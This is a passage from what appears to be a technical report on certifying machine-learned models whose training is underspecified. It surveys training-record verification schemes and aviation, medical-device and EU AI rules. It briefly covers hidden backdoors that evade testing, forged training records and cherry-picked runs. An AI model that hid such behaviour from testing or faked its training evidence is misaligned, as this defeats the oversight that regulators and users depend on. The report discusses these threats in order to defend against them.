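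PAC-Bayes bounds do not usually describe how ordinary training runs vary with the seed, because the designer has to be able to calculate $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$, for example by choosing $\rho$ to be a Gaussian centered on the trained parameters. Seeds also define a distribution over models, but nobody has a formula for it when the network is large. Like the basic conformal guarantees, these bounds concern new cases from the training distribution, where underspecified models already perform alike.

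### Proving where a model came from

Evidence about a procedure is relevant to a model only if the model came from that procedure. The maker might have used other data, skipped a filtering step or bought the model from someone else. Examining the finished model is an unreliable way to find out. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites arguments that statistical tests on a large model cannot reliably confirm or refute that a particular record was in its training data. It therefore proposes that makers publish a commitment before training starts, which is a short code calculated from a file. If the maker later alters the file, the code no longer matches.

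In Proof-of-Learning, a scheme from 2021, the trainer saves the parameters at intervals, along with the data used between them, and a verifier reruns some of those intervals and compares the results. *SciCheck* (2026) reports that later researchers found ways to fake records that pass this check with less computation than honest training requires.

Cryptographic proofs are stronger. A zero-knowledge proof can convince a verifier that the trainer carried out each update correctly on the committed data, without revealing the data or the parameters. The obstacle is the time needed to produce the proof. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that one such system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step on a fairly small image network. At that rate, proving the 90,000 steps that Xwing allowed for its detector would take more than two and a half years.

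Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, made partial repetition harder to cheat and reduced it to much less computation. At every step, their software records a fingerprint of the parameters, the optimiser's internal state and the batch of data, and links each record to the one before. It also replays a random 1% of the steps. If replay were the only safeguard, a trainer who tampered with $k$ steps would escape with probability $0.99^k$, so the chance of detection would be 95% for 299 altered steps but only 1% for one. The fingerprints make it harder to insert a small change between steps undetected. In experiments on a model with 100 million parameters, the system almost always detected random changes to the parameters, and it still caught meaningful changes when Liu and Sharma optimised them to evade the fingerprint.

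The practical version of *Training Witnesses* relies on the engineering assumption that the trainer cannot forge or modify the scrambled program that signs the records. The verifier also needs the starting parameters. Checking that the trainer left out a particular piece of data requires access to both the training data and the finished model.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have designed, but not yet built, a system for verifying how the largest models were trained. The developer would commit to the architecture, the data and the starting parameters in advance, and publish codes for intermediate results during training. A device on the network cables would independently record the traffic between computers, so that the developer could not invent a training run. An auditor would then demand proofs for randomly chosen steps. The team expects a proof of concept to take about three years and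 lists 13 open problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that activate only some of their parameters for each input, both of which are common at the frontier.

| Scheme | What it establishes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Each update followed the declared rules | About 15 minutes of proving per step on a small image network |
| *Training Witnesses* | The run used the declared data and updates, with a high chance of detecting substantial cheating | At most 19% more time and 11% more memory for a model with 2 billion parameters |
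| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design | The same for pretraining at the frontier | Estimated at 2–10% of the cost of training |
| *zkLLMPoT* | The committed model gets a stated score on the auditor's data | 131 seconds of proving for the main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters |

In the last scheme, Liang and colleagues gave up on proving the training steps. Instead, the maker commits to the finished parameters, the auditor then chooses the test data, and the maker proves the model's score without revealing the parameters. Because the maker commits first, it cannot adjust the model to fit the test. The method's full name calls it a proof of training, but it certifies a frozen model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a middle option, in which the proof covers one property of the training, such as whether the maker added the noise it promised for privacy.

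If a training procedure is underspecified, even a perfect record of it does not show how the resulting model behaves. Conversely, *OVIG* (2026) observes that checks on final behaviour do not establish that a provider followed the declared process. Ginjala and colleagues could have attached a perfect record to each of their six speech recognisers, and none of the records would have shown which recognisers did badly on Common Voice. A record that includes the seed identifies exactly one model, but someone still has to test that model to find out how it behaves.

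A record of one run also omits the runs that the maker discarded. A maker could train twenty detectors, keep a valid record of each and submit the one that happened to do best on the certifier's test. Regulators could prevent this by requiring makers to register every run before it starts, with a seed chosen by someone else. *SciCheck* notes that developers often search for good settings as they go. If engineers adjust the settings by hand for each release, their decisions are part of the procedure, and a certifier cannot repeat those decisions by rerunning the code with a new seed.

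Training records are most useful against dishonesty that tests cannot detect. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can hide bad behaviour from any feasible testing, and a record that rules out undeclared data and updates removes some of the ways to do it. Records can also show that evidence about a training procedure applies to a particular system. The 299 acceptable retrainings support the detector in the aircraft only if a record shows that it was trained with the same data and settings, and with a seed drawn in the same way.

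## What regulators and standards approve: the model, the procedure or both

Certification can cover both the model and the training procedure. The main regimes in aviation, medicine and general AI law all assess a particular system and also call for some evidence about how its maker trained it. They differ in how much evidence they call for and in what a maker must do before releasing a retrained model.

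### Europe's aviation regulator

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations for machine learning in the second issue of a concept paper, published in March 2024. The paper is guidance without legal force, but EASA can apply it to individual certification projects. The paper rules out systems that keep learning in service, so any model EASA approves under it is frozen.

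Before training, the applicant describes the architecture, the loss, the method for setting the initial parameters, and the acceptable levels of error and stability. After training, the applicant tests the model against those plans. Six of the paper's objectives are the most relevant to underspecification.

| Objective | What the applicant should provide | Subject of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | A numerical limit on the gap between error in development and error in use | Procedure or model, depending on the method |
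| LM-07 | Evidence that training is reproducible | Procedure |
| LM-11 | An analysis of the learning algorithm's stability | Procedure |
| LM-12 | Tests of the trained model's stability when its inputs vary, across all the conditions of use | Frozen model |
| LM-13 | Tests of the trained model in adverse conditions, such as snow and fog | Frozen model |
| LM-14 | A check of the LM-04 limit on the test data | Frozen model |

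The limit in LM-04 is called a generalisation bound. EASA defines it as a probability over the training sets that the developers might have drawn:

$$P_{D}\big(G(f, D) < \varepsilon\big) > 1 - \delta.$$

Here $G$ is the gap, $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable gap, and $\delta$ is the chance that an unlucky training set breaks the promise. One classical bound depends on the number of training cases $N$ and on the VC dimension $d$ of the model family, which is the size of the largest set of cases that the family can label in every possible way. In the form EASA gives, it is

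$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

This bound holds for every model in the family at once, so it covers whichever model the seed produces, but it is very loose. Xwing used 27,509 real photographs to train and choose its runway detector. With $N = 27{,}509$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the formula allows a gap of 38 percentage points even for a family with a VC dimension of only 1,000. Reducing the gap to one point would take about 124 million photographs. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, and EASA acknowledges that their bounds are often too large to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data.

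For now, applicants can instead calculate a bound from a large test set. For one model chosen in advance, 10,000 independent test cases give a margin of about 1.4 percentage points. This turns an objective that was originally a guarantee about training into a test of the frozen model. Neither kind of bound covers cases outside the population that supplied the data.

LM-11 comes closest to the retraining test that D'Amour and colleagues used. EASA mentions several disturbances an applicant could study, including replaced data points, wrong labels, random initial parameters and changes to the optimiser. The obvious way to study each is to vary it and retrain the model. The methods EASA suggests for LM-07, such as resampling the data, also usually involve training several models. But EASA does not specify how many runs an applicant should make or how closely the results should agree.

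The choice of measurements matters at least as much as the number of runs. For a related objective, EASA proposes measuring a model's variance by the variance of its error on the training data. Copies from an underspecified procedure can have almost the same error on that data, so an applicant could easily meet the objective even if the copies behave differently in low sun. The tests for LM-12 and LM-13 are more likely to expose such differences, but the applicant is required to run them only on the trained model. An applicant who ran them on every copy made for LM-11 would be carrying out the full retraining test.

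In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) gave two reasons for looking at training. It argued that a learned model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it", and that developers may be unable to describe the behaviour fully through requirements. The first reason is too strong as a claim about what a frozen model does, but it holds for what an inspector can reasonably believe about untested landings.

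A retrained model is a change to an approved design, and existing European rules require approval for such changes. EASA has not finished its rules for machine learning. The agency is basing them on the 2024 concept paper, according to the terms of reference in its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. It published a first proposal in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not replied to them by September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that can operate with no person present.

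### An industry standard for less critical functions

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are preparing a joint standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. Developers who follow it should be able to show that they comply with EASA's coming rules, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025).

The document is still a draft, and progress has been slow. The committee's August 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target date of June 2026 and reported that a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting guidance to follow in June 2027.

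The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE applies to a "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. It treats a deployed model as frozen, ordinary software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The draft also sets objectives for the learning process, because the committee found that people cannot directly understand a complex model's design or trace it to the functions it serves. The safeguards in the presentation include requirements for performance, data quality and process, but not repeated training.

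The first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment. It also excludes functions that need a software level above C, a limit the committee intends as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. Durand and colleagues' runway detector would only just qualify. The limit avoids the hardest statistical problem, since no feasible test can show that a model fails less than once in a billion hours. It also applies however strong the evidence is, even to a system like the one Christensen and colleagues verified by checking every entry in a table.

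### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest towards approving a procedure. A manufacturer that significantly modifies an authorised medical device generally has to make a new submission, as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. An optional predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for specified changes in advance. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is an August 2025 reissue of a December 2024 document.

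Suppose a company sells a network that finds diabetic eye disease in photographs from one type of camera, and it expects to add a second type later. The plan would work like this:

1. The company describes the modification. It will retrain the network so that it also works with the second camera, without changing its medical purpose.
2. It writes a protocol for collecting the new data, retraining the network, testing the result and sending the update to clinics. The protocol includes the scores that the new version must reach.
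3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the change.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the first version of the device. Once authorised, the plan is itself a technological characteristic of the device, in the terms that FDA officials use.
5. When the second camera arrives, the company follows the protocol. If the new version reaches the required scores, the company can release it without another submission. If it does not, the plan gives no permission to release it.

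A change outside the plan, such as using the network to detect a different disease, would generally need a new submission.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, almost five years before finishing its guidance on predetermined change control plans. The agency later drew attention to the manufacturer's use of such a plan for future modifications.

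When the FDA approves a plan, it approves a training procedure and a protocol with tests that every new model must pass. Testing each model avoids the limit that Luo and Barber proved, because the FDA does not need to know in advance that the procedure usually returns good models. But the tests then have to detect the bad ones.

Let $q$ be the share of retrainings that give an unacceptable model, and let $c$ be the probability that the tests catch such a model. If acceptable models always pass, the probability that a released model is unacceptable is

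$$\frac{q(1-c)}{q(1-c) + (1-q)}.$$

Suppose that a fifth of retrained networks do badly on the second camera. If the protocol includes enough photographs from that camera to catch 95% of these bad networks, about 1.2% of released networks will be bad. If it includes only photographs from the first camera, the test may catch none, which would leave 20% of released networks bad. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten retinal networks, which performed alike on familiar cameras but varied more on a new one.

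The FDA does not require manufacturers to train several copies of a network with different seeds. A manufacturer could do so before submitting a plan, to find the tests on which the copies' results differ and include those tests in the protocol. Retraining until a network passes is riskier because each attempt on the same test data is another chance to pass by luck, so the protocol would have to limit the number of attempts or require new test data.

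### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers many more products than aircraft and medical devices. The systems it classes as high-risk include those that employers use in hiring and those that banks use to assess credit. The provider of such a system must show that it is accurate and robust enough for its purpose and document the training methods and data, but the Act does not require a second training run.

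For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider carries out this assessment itself. The result is the provider's own declaration, not a certificate in ISO's sense, which requires an independent body. When an independent body takes part, it examines both the provider's quality management system and the product's technical documentation, so it assesses a process as well as a system.

Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes to it do not count as substantial under Article 43(4) if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

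This resembles an FDA plan, but the FDA reads the plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, whereas a provider that assesses its own system also judges its own plan. The definition of a substantial modification also raises a problem if the training procedure is underspecified. A provider that retrains a hiring system without having planned to must decide whether the change affects compliance. If it repeats only the original accuracy test, it may see no difference, even though the new model treats some group of applicants worse than the old one did.

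The AI Omnibus, an EU law amending the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It delays providers' duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also lists a delay from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

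The European Commission can also lift some of the Act's high-risk requirements where a sector's own rules already contain equivalent ones. It must adopt the measures for this by 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' note *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. In aviation, the Act works through EASA, whose 2025 proposal responds to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### When evidence about one model counts for another

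The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. Their developers can show that they meet their duties by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories assess each of these models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and report the results to the EU's AI Office.

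The code reduces this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. A developer that wants to use this provision has to establish three things about the new model:

- It does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the risk.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
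- It knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, behavioural tendencies or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk.

If the model qualifies, the developer does not have to arrange an independent external evaluation. The developer also does not have to publish a summary of its safety report (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). Companies evidently expect to need the provision, since the safety framework template from the evaluation organisation METR (2025) has a section on it.

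This is the clearest case of a regime that treats a test of one model as evidence about another. Underspecification directly challenges such a regime, because models from an underspecified procedure score equally on the test but can behave differently in other conditions. For example, Ginjala and colleagues' six speech recognisers were almost indistinguishable on familiar recordings but differed widely on unfamiliar ones.

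The condition about known differences does not solve this. If a developer repeated a pretraining run with a new seed, the two models would have the same architecture, data and safeguards, and the developer would know of no relevant difference until it tested for one. The full evaluation of the reference model covers only one run, so it gives little information about how often such runs go wrong.

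The inference is stronger for what a model can do than for what it tends to do. A model that does badly on virology questions is unlikely to be much help to someone making a biological weapon, whatever its training seed. Miller and colleagues also found that models with similar accuracy on one dataset often have similar accuracy on another. Low benchmark scores are therefore reasonable evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, if the benchmarks measure that ability. They are much weaker evidence that it will refuse a harmful request or behave honestly in an unusual situation, since two equally able models can differ in both.

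How closely the two models are related also matters. Among the small language models Chang and colleagues studied, those from the same pretraining run had more similar weaknesses than those from separate runs. If much larger models behave similarly, an evaluation of the reference model should carry over fairly well to a lightly modified version of it, and less well to a model the developer pretrained again from the start. The code's three conditions treat both cases the same way.

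A developer could check the inference with moderate effort by repeating a few of the full evaluations on the new model, especially those that concern behaviour. Any disagreement with the original results would show that the benchmarks had missed something important.

### Building a safety argument with AMLAS

Whatever a regulator requires, the maker has to organise the evidence into a case that the system is safe. Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published a method for this in 2021, called Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems, or AMLAS. It is free guidance with no legal force. It has six stages:

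1. Identify the safety requirements of the whole system that the learned component has to meet.
2. Translate them into requirements for performance and robustness that developers can test on a model.
3. Collect the data, and justify the claim that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Train candidate models, choose one, and keep a log of the decisions and the reasons for them.
5. Verify the chosen model on data that its developers have not seen.
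6. Install the model in the system and test it there.

At each stage, the maker writes down a claim, the evidence for it and the argument that connects them. For a car that must stop for pedestrians, the system requirement might be to detect anyone on a crossing from 50 metres away. The second stage could turn this into a maximum number of consecutive camera frames in which the detector may miss someone, and require that the limit also hold in rain. A reviewer can then challenge each step separately, for example by asking why the team chose that number of frames.

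AMLAS deals more directly with missing requirements than with underspecification. A maker who follows it has to justify how "detect pedestrians" was turned into a measurable requirement, and a reviewer may notice that the requirement omits wheelchair users. The log from the fourth stage records how the team reached its model, but the safety case rests mainly on the verification of that one model. If the maker retrains it, the argument about requirements may stay the same, but the maker needs new evidence from training, verification and installation.

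A maker could also claim that the training procedure produces acceptable models whatever the seed, and support the claim with stress-test results from several models trained with different seeds. The method allows this claim but does not require it.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Object of the assessment | Evidence about training | What a retrained model needs | Repeated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
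| EASA's 2024 guidance | Frozen model within an aviation system | Plans, data, training results, reproducibility and stability of the algorithm | Approval as a design change | Implied by the stability analysis, with no set number of runs |
| ARP6983/ED-324 (draft) | Models and their data processing, as one unit | Requirements for data quality and the learning process | New evidence for the changed unit | Not among the listed safeguards |
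| FDA change control plan | Device, plus a protocol for specified changes | Data and retraining methods in the protocol | A pass under the protocol, or a new submission if the change is outside the plan | Not required |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | System, and sometimes the maker's quality management | Documented methods and data | A new assessment if the modification is substantial | Not required |
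| EU Code of Practice | General-purpose model | Information on the model and its safeguards | A new risk assessment, or a lighter one if the model is similarly safe | Not required |
| AMLAS | Safety argument for one learned component | Data justification and a log of development decisions | New evidence for the affected stages | Not required |

These differences partly reflect how often each regulator expects products to change. Aircraft designs change slowly, and EASA can insist on approving each change. Medical software improves as hospitals supply more data, so the FDA looked for a way to allow updates without a full review each time. The EU took the term "substantial modification" from its existing product laws, where the concept already determined when an altered product needed a new assessment.

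EASA's 2026 paper also contains a more general principle for deciding how closely to examine a process, which it applies to AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. A tool may not need approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool needs approval to a standard that depends on the risk. The concept paper applies similar reasoning to training software and hardware, which an applicant must qualify to the extent that the safety case relies on them.

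A training procedure can be seen as a tool whose output is a model. On this view, a certifier can ignore the training if engineers have fully verified the model, for example by comparing a collision-avoidance network with every entry in a complete table. Nobody can verify a runway detector that completely, so the certifier has to ask which untested behaviours the safety case assumes, and whether there is evidence that the training procedure reliably produces them.
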